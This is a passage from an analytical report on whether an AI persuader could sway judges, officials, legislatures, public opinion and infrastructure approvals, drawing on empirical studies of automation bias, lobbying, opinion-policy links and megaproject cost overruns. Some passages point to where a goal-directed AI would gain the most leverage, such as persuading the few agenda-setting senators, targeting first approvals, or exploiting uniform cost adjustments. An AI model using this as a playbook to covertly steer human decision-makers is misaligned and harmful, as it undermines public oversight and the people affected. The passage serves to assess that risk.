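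In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth of prompts, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over more important work, asking the AI to assess which decision was right, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from the judge. These are shares of prompts, not cases, so they don't show how many rulings the AI influenced.

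Appeals did not increase, and may have fallen slightly. This is only weak evidence that the rulings were as good as before. Appeals in Pakistan often take years, and a losing party might give up because polished reasons make a bad ruling look harder to challenge. Since language models tend to be socially progressive, Mehmood and colleagues also checked whether JudgeGPT had changed how judges wrote about women and religion in their rulings, and found little sign that it had.

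The experiment shows that some judges will delegate their reasoning to an AI, but it does not show how much an AI with its own goal could influence them, because JudgeGPT had no side to argue for.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on identification tasks in which an AI sometimes gave wrong advice. It estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but so may West Point's selective admissions.

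According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the software's design and whether people have to answer for their mistakes. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct errors when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably.

A permitting official who must defend her decision in court has good reason to check the AI's work. But if the file runs to thousands of pages, checking takes weeks, and an official who has found the AI reliable may not think it worth the trouble.

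None of these studies of judges, cadets and members of the public had an AI argue one party's case to a sitting judge, and none tested permitting officials or contract evaluators. They therefore don't measure how much an AI could persuade the gatekeepers in the power-line case.

### When the reasons come from an AI too

An official who must give reasons for a decision does not have to think of them herself. Suppose a commissioner has 4,000 pages of testimony about a proposed power line. She asks an AI to summarize it, recommend a decision and draft the order. The draft applies the right criteria, answers the main objections and cites testimony for each finding. Her colleagues sign it, and a court would probably uphold it.

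The court would probably also have upheld a well-drafted order rejecting the line, if there was decent evidence on both sides. In a close case, the rules permit either result, and whoever influences the AI could determine which one the commission reaches. If the evidence clearly favored one side, the AI would have to distort it to justify the opposite result, and the losing side could point this out. Procedure therefore protects better against indefensible decisions than against a biased choice between defensible ones. When courts defer more to agencies, as they must after *Seven County*, more decisions count as defensible.

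Writing out the reasons can also test a decision. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify a conclusion on paper and couldn't. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that in an area of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. Deciding first keeps the AI from choosing the outcome. But a language model can write a fluent defense of almost any conclusion, so a judge who leaves the drafting to one may never discover that her reasoning doesn't hold up.

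Opponents can catch some of what officials miss, and can easily find out that a cited case does not exist. PYMNTS reports that two federal judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. An accurate but one-sided summary is harder to challenge, and the losing party may never learn that the official relied on it. Opponents may also miss a mistake if they check the order with the same AI model that wrote it.

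Many official decisions are made without anyone arguing the other side. Police usually apply for a search warrant without the suspect knowing, and a routine permit or a small purchase may draw no objections. If an official in such a case takes both her conclusion and her reasons from an AI, she may never hear from anyone with a motive to check them.

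## Statistical studies of whether public opinion and lobbying change policy

A persuader who can't easily sway a judge or a commissioner might sway the public instead and count on officials to follow. Political scientists have long studied whether officials do follow, using polls, lists of laws and records of lobbying campaigns. None of the main studies involved AI, and the opinions they measured had mostly formed over years rather than in one short conversation. They still give a rough idea of how much a shift in public opinion would change policy if an AI could produce a lasting one.

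### How often the majority gets its way

Researchers measure the link between opinion and policy in two ways, and the results can differ greatly. *Responsiveness* means that policies with more support are more likely to be in force. *Congruence* means that policy matches what the majority wants. Suppose every state adopts a policy once support for it reaches 65%. Policy is then highly responsive, but it is not congruent in a state where 60% of people want the policy, because that state does not have it.

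In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated support for 39 policies in each US state, on subjects from abortion to education. Policy responded strongly to opinion but matched the majority's view only half the time. Matsusaka (2010) found a match 59% of the time for ten high-profile issues, nine points better than chance. A persuader who raises support in a state from 48% to 52% may therefore not change policy, because legislators may not act until support is much higher.

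Policy matches public opinion slightly more often in Europe. Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2018), in *The opinion‐policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions*, compared polls on 20 specific policies, such as smoking bans in bars, with the policies in force in 31 countries. The two matched in 63% of cases. Whether they matched depended far more on the issue than on the country. Policy on military involvement in Afghanistan matched majority opinion in every country with data, but policy on alcohol warning labels did so in only 7% of countries.

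Rasmussen and colleagues also tested whether political institutions alter the link between public opinion and policy. Electoral systems, federalism, EU membership and the balance of power between government and parliament made no detectable difference. Only a second chamber of parliament did. The estimated chance that policy matched public opinion was 57% in countries with two chambers and 69% in countries with one. The researchers suspect that most institutions can both strengthen and weaken the link, because a body that can veto a popular law can also veto an unpopular one.

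Veto points can still defeat a persuader who wants a new law, even though a blocked unpopular proposal counts as a success for the public in measures of congruence. The match between opinion and policy also doesn't prove that opinion drives policy, because Rasmussen and colleagues compared the two at a single point in time, and people may come to like the laws they already live under.

Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki's *Collective Representation in Congress* tracks individual bills, which shows where popular proposals failed. It uses large annual surveys that asked Americans about 103 important issues before Congress between 2006 and 2022. Congress did what the majority wanted on 55% of them. Of the 95 bills that needed approval from both chambers, the House passed 87% of those with majority public support, and the Senate passed 54%. Both chambers passed about 51% of the popular bills, compared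 with 31% of the unpopular ones.

### Whose opinion counts

The best-known American study suggests that persuading ordinary people does almost nothing to change policy. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published an analysis of 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether each change happened within four years, then estimated how much the outcome depended on the views of people with middle incomes, the views of people richer than 90% of the population, and the positions of interest groups.

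When Gilens and Page tested the influence of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups separately, each group appeared to matter. When they put all three into a single model, the estimated influence was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but fell to nearly zero (0.03) for average citizens. Journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page did not use that word for their result.

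Bashir (2015) argued that the method could not support this conclusion. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. Even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, the correlation between the two groups' views was 0.78, where 1 would mean they always moved together. Bashir simulated data with the same correlation and set each group's true influence himself. When he gave average citizens an influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated their influence as essentially zero in over 20% of trials.

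He also looked at the 185 cases in which the two groups were on opposite sides. Middle-income Americans got their way in 47% of them. However, Bashir notes that they were more likely than the affluent to prefer the status quo in these cases, and about two-thirds of all the proposed changes in the data did not happen. Middle-income Americans might therefore have been expected to win more than half the time, so the 47% is weaker evidence of their influence than it appears.

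If Gilens and Page are right, an AI trying to change policy should persuade the affluent rather than the average voter, but Bashir's criticism, if correct, means their data can't show whom it should persuade. Either way, even overwhelming support doesn't guarantee that policy will change. Changes favored by at least 80% of middle-income people happened 47% of the time, and changes favored by at least 80% of the affluent happened 52% of the time. Changes that neither group favored still happened 23% of the time.

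### What lobbying achieves

A persuader could also lobby, as companies and campaign groups already do. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of recent lobbying campaigns had failed to change policy. The organizations that played a major role spent an average of $2 million a year each on lobbying, according to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*.

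Money made little difference to who won the lobbying contests studied in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Nearly every issue had just two sides, and the side with more lobbyists, larger donations and bigger budgets won only half the time, according to Endeavors, a research magazine at the University of North Carolina. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, according to the publisher's summary.

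Money may still affect policy. Hard fights probably attract more spending, which would hide some of its effect. Rich interests may also have won the laws they wanted years ago and now only have to defend them. Baumgartner told Endeavors, "It's not that money doesn't matter", and he thinks the political system is biased toward the wealthy.

Defending an existing policy is much easier than changing it. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, groups protecting the status quo often don't need to respond to a challenge, because far more people want changes than policymakers have time to listen to. This is a problem for an AI whose main advantage over expert debaters was that it could say more in the same time. In Washington, that advantage would work rather like a bigger budget, and offices there already receive more arguments than they can read.

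A 40% success rate can also look impressive. A Progressive Policy Institute commentary calls it "batting champion territory", given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. On the issues it describes, opposing forces hold each other in check for years until policy suddenly moves, usually in favor of whoever has prepared best. An AI could keep a campaign ready for a decade at little cost, which might help more in such a contest than being persuasive on any particular day.

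Gilens and Page's finding that interest groups have real influence seems to conflict with these results, and Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) treats the two studies as a puzzle. But Gilens and Page counted which groups were on each side, while Baumgartner's team looked at what the sides spent. Both studies also found that policy can't be predicted very well from who wants it. Gilens and Page's full model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

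### Where opinion stalls and where it gets through

Popular proposals often fail because the people who can schedule a vote don't. In Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki's data, the House passed 22 bills on which the Senate never voted, and 19 of those had majority support. More than 90% of Democratic voters and more than 80% of Republican voters supported a bill to require background checks for gun buyers, but it died in the Senate. An AI could hardly have increased that support, and would have done better to persuade the few senators who decide what comes to a vote.

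Supermajority rules have a similar effect. The Senate's 60-vote threshold usually lets the minority party stop a bill that divides the parties, even if most of the country wants it. Public support made a bill more likely to pass the House but had no relationship with its chances in the Senate. The Senate also stopped many unpopular bills, so 35 of the 43 bills that passed both chambers had majority support. Public opinion therefore seems more effective at preventing unpopular laws than at producing popular ones, which again favors a persuader who wants to block a bill.

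Policy follows opinion more closely on issues that get a lot of attention. Rasmussen and colleagues found that policy matched opinion more on issues that the *Financial Times* covered more, and on issues where the majority was larger. Politicians probably know more about what voters want on these issues and have more to fear from ignoring it. But people are likely to have firmer views on a famous issue and to hear from both sides, so a persuader will find their opinions hard to move. On an obscure issue their opinions may move easily, but politicians have less reason to act on them.

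Referendums remove most of the intermediaries, so each persuaded voter counts directly. Matsusaka (2025) compared state legislators' votes on certain laws with how their districts voted when the same laws went to a referendum. The legislators had sided with the district's majority 66% of the time. In the other third of cases, winning over the district would not have won the legislator's vote.

A small shift in opinion can have large consequences when an election is close. In mid-2009, the Democrats gained their sixtieth Senate seat when Al Franken, who had won Minnesota by a few hundred votes, took office. They kept all 60 seats only until January 2010. The 111th Congress passed five of the six most popular proposals it considered, although all six divided the parties. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki credit this largely to the sixtieth seat. A persuader who had changed a few hundred minds in Minnesota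 could have affected national policy more than one who shifted national opinion on a single bill by several points.

### How far a campaign could move a majority

Suppose 48% of voters support a proposal, a campaign uses AI to argue for it, and 12% of voters agree to talk, as in the Reddit experiment. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the largest effects on voting intentions were about 10 percentage points. Using that figure here is generous, because it measures the gap between two groups that AIs had pushed in opposite directions.

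Support then rises by 12% of 10 points, or 1.2 points, from 48% to 49.2%. The proposal still loses, but it would have won if support had started at 49.5%.

The table shows the result for other levels of reach. The later columns assume the effect fades as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with about 40% left after a month and 15% after ten months.

| Share of voters who talk to the AI | Support on the same day | A month later | Ten months later |
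|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 49.2% | 48.5% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 48.3% |
| 50% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| 100% | 58.0% | 52.0% | 49.5% |

To win a referendum held the same day, the campaign has to talk to more than a fifth of all voters. If the vote is a month away, it has to talk to more than half of them. If the proposal needs 60%, the campaign can't win even by talking to everyone. All this assumes that the other side does nothing.

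In a legislature, crossing 50% would matter much less. Moving from 49% to 51% would probably make little difference to a senator, who may not even trust the poll to be that precise. Popular bills in Congress passed 51% of the time and unpopular ones 31%, but those groups include bills that nearly everyone wanted and bills that hardly anyone did. A campaign that turned a narrow minority into a narrow majority would therefore probably raise a bill's chances by less than 20 points.

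### What rulers might do with cheaper persuasion

Unlike a campaign trying to win one decision, a government has to win many and may not yet know what it will want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a ruling elite that needs majority support for whatever policy it prefers, and whose preference may change from one period to the next. The elite can pay to shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

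Suppose the elite values getting its way in any year at 100 units, and shifting public support by *x* percentage points costs *x*² units. The elite will then pay for a shift of up to ten points. This year it wants a policy that 65% of the public supports, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone. There is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year. If it does, it will give up, because bringing support down from 65% to 50% would cost 225 units.

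Now suppose AI makes persuasion four times cheaper. The same shift would cost about 56 units, which is worth paying. Starting early is better still, because two small shifts cost less than one big one. The elite's best plan is to spend about 6 units this year to lower support for the policy to 60%, while still carrying the policy out. If it later changes its mind, lowering support by the last ten points will cost another 25 units. This plan costs about 19 units on average, compared with 28 if the elite waits.

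Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model either leaves opinion unchanged or moves it toward an even split, and does so faster as persuasion gets cheaper. Altman has nearly the opposite worry, that a model will nudge everyone toward the same belief. A ruler who can persuade cheaply doesn't want a consensus, because it is expensive to undo.

Competition can change this. If two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, an even split is risky for the one in office because its rival can easily create an opposing majority. With persuasion at the original price, the elite in office could protect a policy by raising its support to 60%, since the rival would gain nothing by spending 100 units to overturn it. At a quarter of the price, it would need 70%. If persuasion became more than 25 times cheaper, even unanimous support would not be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest,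 a consensus can likewise last when persuasion is expensive, but opinion moves to an even split when persuasion is very cheap.

The model isn't based on data, and it has no veto players, so a bare majority of the public can enact anything. This fits a country where a leader governs by referendum much better than the US Senate. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the elite moved it until someone pays to move it again. If most of a chatbot's effect disappears within ten months, an elite that spent money this year to prepare for next year's change of plan would have to pay for most of the shift again.

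## Statistics on why large infrastructure projects fail

A persuader who has won every approval still has to get the project built. Most research on this stage concerns *megaprojects*, very large and complex projects that typically cost a billion dollars or more. Much of it comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen. By his figures, hardly any large projects succeed. Persuading people to approve a project is worth less if the project is likely to fail, so how much these figures limit what a persuader could achieve depends on what Flyvbjerg counts as a failure.

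### How often projects miss their targets

Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner based a 2023 book on a database of more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5% of the projects went over budget, over schedule or both, and fewer than 1% met both targets and delivered the promised benefits. The database has since grown to more than 22,000 projects, and the results have barely changed. Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) puts the share that met all three targets at about 0.5%.

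Half of the projects, however, came in on budget or better. Only 8% were both on budget and on time, so about 42% were late but cost no more than planned. A late project can still deliver what was planned, such as a power line finished a year behind schedule.

The 0.5% figure may be based on much less data than the others. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) reports that an earlier version of the database had both cost and benefit figures for only 2,062 public projects. If the newer figure comes from a sample of similar size, it represents about ten successful projects.

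Projects that miss their targets often get built anyway. The Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times its estimate, but it is now one of the best-known buildings in the world. The 0.5% figure is therefore mainly evidence of how much later, costlier and less useful projects turn out to be than their promoters said. It isn't the chance that a persuader gets what it asked for, and it can't serve as an upper limit on what persuasion achieves.

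Cost overruns vary greatly with the kind of project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final costs of 11,011 projects, adjusted for inflation, with the estimates when the final decision to invest was made. The table shows eight of the paper's 23 project types.

| Type of project | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
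|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Power lines are among the safest projects on the list. The sample is small, but it suggests that the power line company's main difficulty will be getting permission, and that it will probably then build the line for roughly the expected price. A company that wanted a nuclear plant would have serious trouble with both permission and construction. A persuader that only wants electricity could avoid much of this trouble by asking for a solar farm.

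Flyvbjerg and colleagues think solar farms do well because they are *modular*, meaning builders repeat the same simple unit thousands of times. They class four project types as modular and report an average overrun of 12% for these, compared with 54% for the rest. But the four are the types with the lowest overruns in the data, so there would be a gap whether or not modularity caused it. Roads, which they did not class as modular, did almost as well as pipelines, one of the four modular types.

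Averages are also a poor guide to the worst cases. In the researchers' fitted curve for the largest overruns outside the four modular types, projects that cost at least four times their estimate are about half as common as those that cost at least twice. With extremes this frequent, the average doesn't settle as more projects are added, because each new extreme overrun can raise it again. For the modular types, projects that cost at least four times their estimate are only about one-sixth as common as those that cost at least twice.

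### Why the estimates are too low

Flyvbjerg blames two main causes. *Optimism bias* is the honest tendency to expect plans to go better than they do. *Strategic misrepresentation* is deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. If strategic misrepresentation is common, many megaprojects were approved partly because people argued for them with numbers they knew were wrong.

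The accusation that forecasters lie about costs goes back to *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), in which Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl examined 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them, and the average overrun was 28%. They argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters learn, but these errors were mostly underestimates and had not shrunk in 70 years. They doubted that a whole profession could stay naively optimistic for so long and concluded that lying was the best explanation, though they did not claim to have proved it.

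Some direct evidence of lying comes from the planning scholar Martin Wachs's interviews with people who had worked on American transit projects. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had needed to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated cost and raised its projected passenger numbers to please a local politician. But Wachs studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

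Flyvbjerg later gave optimism a larger role, after long discussions with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had favored it as the explanation. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021) describes a scale of political pressure, on which errors are mostly innocent when little is at stake and mostly deliberate when a minister or chief executive must have a certain project. It quotes an engineer who told a consultant that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

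The most important objection is statistical. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that overruns can appear even if nobody lies and the estimates are right on average. Suppose ten proposed roads would each cost $100 million, but five are estimated at $80 million and five at $120 million. A government that can afford five roads picks the five with the lowest estimates, and each goes 25% over its estimate. The government never builds the other five, so it doesn't find out that their estimates were too high.

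Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that promoters sometimes deceive, but they are right that a one-sided pattern of errors does not prove deception. Selection could also explain why overruns have persisted for so long, since it will keep producing them as long as early estimates are uncertain.

The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate a researcher starts from. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (2024), Eliasson reports that 276 Swedish road and rail projects cost on average only 4% more than the estimate at the government's final go-ahead. Before that, a project's estimated cost rose by almost 60% on average between its first appearance in the national plan and the point when it was ready to start, mostly because a minority of projects became vastly more expensive. The government could have canceled these projects as their estimates rose, but it rarely did. If the government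 was really committed from the first estimate, it relied on figures that were far too low, even though the official overrun was small.

English roads have a better record too. *Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) covers all 138 major schemes completed between 2001 and 2016. The median overrun was 2.4%, and 93% of the schemes with data produced benefits worth at least their cost. Schemes completed in the second half of the period typically came in 6% under budget, so at least one organization seems to have learned from experience.

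Chapman presents these results as a challenge to Flyvbjerg, but the two disagree less about roads than their conclusions suggest. The average overrun in England was about 10%, compared with 15% in Flyvbjerg's worldwide data. Most of the English schemes were worth building, but two-thirds had a lower ratio of benefits to costs than their planners had forecast.

Chapman also repeats a complaint that Flyvbjerg's databases do not appear to be openly available, which makes the headline figures hard to check. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors think their sample probably makes projects look better than they are, because organizations that keep good records tend to be well managed. This is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. Flyvbjerg and Budzier also sell advice on large projects through a consultancy, which is another reason for outsiders to want the data.

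Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked the 2002 paper in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, and TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* quotes their statement that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main explanations. Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and eleven co-authors replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018) that sound research needs consistent starting points and must not discard extreme cases. "No evidence at all" is too strong, given what planners told Wachs, but neither a few confessions nor the large samples can show how common lying is. In all these accounts, though, decision makers often approve projects based on numbers that turn out to be too favorable.

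### Winning approval and delivering

All 11,011 projects had already received a final decision to invest. The data therefore cover promoters who had succeeded at persuasion, many of whom then ran into problems that no argument could fix. For example, a strong case for a tunnel does not firm up soft ground or make the drilling machine arrive sooner.

Persuasion can still bring in more money when the first budget runs out. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg quotes former San Francisco mayor Willie Brown, who wrote in a newspaper column that the first budget for a civic project is "really just a down payment". Brown advised starting to dig and making the hole so big that someone has to find the money to fill it. The second request is easier than the first because refusing it would leave the city with a hole. A persuader who follows this advice may well get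 the project, but it will still need continued funding.

Commitment of this kind makes later approvals more likely. A Swedish project officially needs three government decisions before construction can start, but the government hardly ever stops a project that has passed the first. Treating the three decisions as independent would badly underestimate the project's chances. A persuader in Sweden should therefore concentrate on the first decision, when the plans are still vague and nobody can check what they will cost.

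Eliasson reports that landowners and municipalities whose cooperation a project needs can demand outsized compensation because they know the government is unlikely to cancel. An AI that could explain the merits of a railway very well would not help much with a town council that already likes the railway and is holding out for a new station.

If approvers choose the projects that look best on paper, better persuasion can also lead to worse projects. For example, a ministry might be able to fund one of two railways, each worth $1 billion to the public. The first would cost $900 million, and its promoter says so. The second would cost $1.3 billion, but its promoter says $800 million. The ministry chooses the second, and the public ends up $300 million worse off instead of $100 million better off. Flyvbjerg calls this the "survival of the unfittest". An AI that made weak cases sound strong would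 win more approvals this way, and more of the approved projects would disappoint.

Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the choice among 461 Swedish proposals and found that picking those with the best estimated ratio of benefits to costs did much better than picking at random, even when the estimates were very uncertain. But their simulated errors were random. The estimates would be a worse guide if the backers of the worst projects hired the best persuaders.

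Approvers can also get estimates from someone independent of the promoter. Eliasson cites research showing that overruns fell sharply after Norway introduced outside checks on early estimates. He also cites research that found overruns fell in Britain after the government adopted *reference class forecasting*, which adjusts an estimate based on the outcomes of similar projects. A promoter can't change the average overrun of past railways, but can still claim that the new railway is different. Flyvbjerg's co-author Alexander Budzier told the Project Management Institute that the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is people on a project saying it is unique.

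Uniform adjustments have a weakness that a persuasive AI could exploit. If every railway estimate goes up by 40%, the railways' ranking by cost doesn't change, so the promoter who understated costs by the largest share keeps that advantage. Outside checks of each estimate are slower but don't have this problem.

A capable AI might also improve execution by making thorough planning much cheaper. Budzier says that most projects spend 3% to 5% of their cost on planning, while the few that meet all their targets spend 20% to 30%. If more planning helped, the builder would benefit from better engineering without having to be more persuasive.

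### Countries with many veto points

Henisz (2002), in *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment*, found that countries where policy was harder to change tended to adopt telephones and electric power earlier, and to invest more in them. He used records from more than 100 countries over two centuries. To measure how hard policy was to change, he counted the branches of the national government that could veto a change, then adjusted for whether the same party controlled them, since allies rarely block each other. His finding suggests that veto points do more than get in the way of building.

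Henisz's explanation is that investors want protection from future governments. A power station takes decades to pay for itself, and its owners can't move it abroad if a new government seizes it or forces down the price of electricity. The investment is safer when several bodies would have to agree to such a change, so vetoes over the rules can help a builder even if vetoes over the project do not.

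The study's measure leaves out courts and regional governments, which are among the bodies most likely to stop a power line. For the early years, Henisz also had too little economic data to separate the effect of political institutions from the effect of wealth, and rich countries may simply have bought telephones first.

*Interest Groups, Veto Points, and Electricity Infrastructure Deployment* (Henisz and Zelner, 2006) bears more directly on persuasion. It covers state-owned electric utilities in 78 countries between 1970 and 1994. Local interests, labor unions and construction lobbies wanted politicians to build power plants, including wasteful ones. Industrial customers, who use a lot of electricity, pressed for restraint. Where industrial customers made up a larger share of demand, utilities expanded more slowly, but this relationship was weaker in countries with more veto points. Henisz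 and Zelner conclude that veto points make politicians less sensitive to interest groups in general.

The same pressure had less effect on a government that had to satisfy several bodies, which supports the view that institutions weaken persuasion. It doesn't show that the decisions got better, since the weakened pressure was against waste. Henisz and Zelner also inferred the pressure from the mix of customers and did not observe any lobbying. An AI that tried to persuade every veto player at once might lose less of its influence than an ordinary lobby.

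Veto points also seem to protect projects that already have a contract. Bertelli, Mele and Whitford (2019), in *When New Public Management Fails*, analyzed more than 4,000 infrastructure partnerships between governments and private companies in 89 developing and transitional countries. Cancellation was rare everywhere and less likely in countries with more veto points. They think this is because veto points restrain politicians who want to interfere after a contract is signed. It may also be that governments with many veto points only manage to sign contracts that already have broad support. Data on signed contracts can't easily distinguish these two explanations.

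Nuclear power seems to show the reverse. In 1995 the economist Linda Cohen and the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Frances Rosenbluth compared the United States, where the industry had stalled, with Japan, where it was growing fast. Wikisum's *Cohen, McCubbins, and Rosenbluth*, a set of student notes, summarizes their argument. Japan had in effect a single veto player, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which could promise at the start of a project not to change course. An American plant needed the consent of many federal and state officials who answered to different voters. Satisfying them all took more studies and reports, which raised costs, and any official could still refuse late in the process. Officials refused to let some finished plants operate.

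Japan also paid local governments, fishermen and farmers near the plants for their consent, under a national scheme described in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019). According to the student notes, the three researchers expected fewer such deals in the United States, because a payment achieves little when so few plans would satisfy everyone. But two countries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Demand for electricity was growing rapidly in Japan but had fallen off in the United States, where weaker demand would have discouraged new plants under any political system.

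Benson tested a related idea on a database of 1,340 power plants worldwide. In democracies that give regional and local governments more autonomy, nuclear, hydroelectric and coal plants tended to cost more and take longer to build. Gas plants, which pollute less than coal plants and probably attract less opposition, cost about the same either way. If decentralized countries were simply expensive places to build, gas plants should have cost more there too.

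The results for wind and solar farms are harder to interpret. Local autonomy was associated with higher costs in imperfect democracies but lower costs in the most advanced ones, and Benson has no clear explanation for this. He also had no direct measure of local opposition, so he inferred its effect from the kinds of plants that became more expensive.

Flyvbjerg's argument still matters to opponents of a project, because even if they fail to stop a plant, they can delay it or force expensive changes. In an earlier study of large construction projects, he found that each additional year before completion was associated with a cost overrun about 4.6 percentage points higher. A persuader who wins over a county board but ultimately fails to stop the project may therefore make the builder's next investor more cautious.

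These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of a veto depends on when someone can use it. Before approval, the status quo is no power plant, so every veto player is an obstacle for the builder. After approval, the plant or the contract is part of the status quo, and a politician who wants to cancel it has to get past the veto players too. American nuclear plants were in the worst position, because officials could still refuse permission after the builders had spent the money. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and their measures differ. Henisz counted vetoes over national policy, while Benson looked at the autonomy of local governments.

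If the explanation is right, persuasion helps a builder most before the last approval. Veto points help the builder most afterward, because an opponent who could have stopped the project by convincing one official may have to convince several once the contract is signed.

### What the figures leave out

Project statistics usually leave out projects that never started. Suppose companies propose 100 power lines, 20 of them reach a final decision to invest, and 10 of those finish on budget. The recorded success rate would be 50%, but a new proposal would have only a 10% chance of being built on budget. Better persuasion might have saved some of the 80 missing lines, while others may have been bad ideas that deserved to fail. A database of projects that went ahead can't show how many of each there were.

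Henisz's research partly avoids this problem because he counted telephones and generating capacity instead of projects. A country that built few power stations appears in his data whether officials blocked them or nobody proposed any. But we can't tell from his figures which happened.

Even for completed projects, the effect of vetoes is hard to separate from the effect of poor management. A line that opens three years late may have had an incompetent contractor, a lawsuit, or a good contractor who left because of the lawsuit. Sweden keeps better records than most countries, but Eliasson found that its planning documents rarely show how much each change added to the cost. The same total can therefore include a new bridge that a town council insisted on and a foundation that an engineer forgot.

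The figures also describe construction projects, but many goals that people attribute to a persuasive AI require little or no construction. Neither a law that exempts AI companies from a safety rule nor the appointment of a friendly regulator requires building anything. Someone who wants to stop a project benefits from poor execution.

Computer systems are a closer match for some of these goals. They make up almost half of the 11,011 projects, and those that went more than 50% over budget exceeded it by 447% on average, according to strategy+business. So an AI that persuaded a government to replace its tax software might win the contract and then fail to deliver for years. But many of these projects involved building something new, and giving officials access to an existing chatbot is much simpler.

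The record of megaprojects is most relevant to scenarios in which an AI needs factories, power plants and robots before it can do without human workers. The AI would have to complete many large projects, some of kinds nobody has built before. Past overruns suggest that these would take longer and cost more than planned, unless the AI could manage construction much better than people have.

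## Projects that won public or political support and were blocked or delayed

Statistics on large projects rarely show whether a veto or a bad plan caused a delay, but the history of a single project often does. A California railway, two power lines from Quebec and the current wave of data centers each had votes, powerful supporters or a great deal of money behind them. They are well known partly because they ran into trouble, so they can't show how often projects with support fail to get built, but they can help identify the stages at which support wasn't enough.

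### California's high-speed railway

In November 2008, almost 53% of California voters approved $9.95 billion in state bonds, most of it for a high-speed railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its promoters expected the line to cost about $33 billion and open by 2020, but it has not yet carried any passengers. KPBS's *High-speed rail board limits CEO contract authority after $600,000 travel scandal* (2026) puts the cost at $126 billion, though part of the increase is inflation.

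The bonds covered just over a quarter of the original cost estimate. The rest had to come from Congress, the state legislature and private investors, and the vote did not bind any of them. The federal government contributed about $3.5 billion in 2009 and 2010. Then Republicans won the House of Representatives, and Congress provided almost nothing more for a decade. In 2012, the state senate released the first construction money with exactly the number of votes it needed.

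Opponents were able to sue over the same promises that had made voters more likely to approve the bonds. Under the ballot measure, the rail authority could not spend bond money on construction until it had identified the funds for a whole usable section of line and finished the environmental reviews for it. Kings County, a farming county on the route, sued in 2011 with two of its residents, arguing that the authority had done neither. A judge agreed in 2013 and, in a related case, refused to approve the sale of the bonds. An appeals court reversed both rulings the next year. The lawsuit probably delayed the project by months rather than years, because the federal government had let the authority spend its federal money first.

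Bad planning did more damage. The authority signed its first big construction contract in 2013, when it owned hardly any of the roughly 2,000 pieces of land it needed in the Central Valley. It also had not settled with utility companies and railroads about moving their pipes, cables and tracks. Contractors charged for the resulting delays. In 2018, the state auditor found that cost overruns on the Central Valley contracts had reached $600 million, partly because of this early start.

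Landowners delayed the work but could not stop it, because the state can force them to sell. If the authority had bought the land first, it would have met the same resistance without paying builders to stand idle, so most of this delay is better blamed on planning. However, the authority's federal stimulus money came with a deadline of September 2017, and it might have lost the money by waiting for the land.

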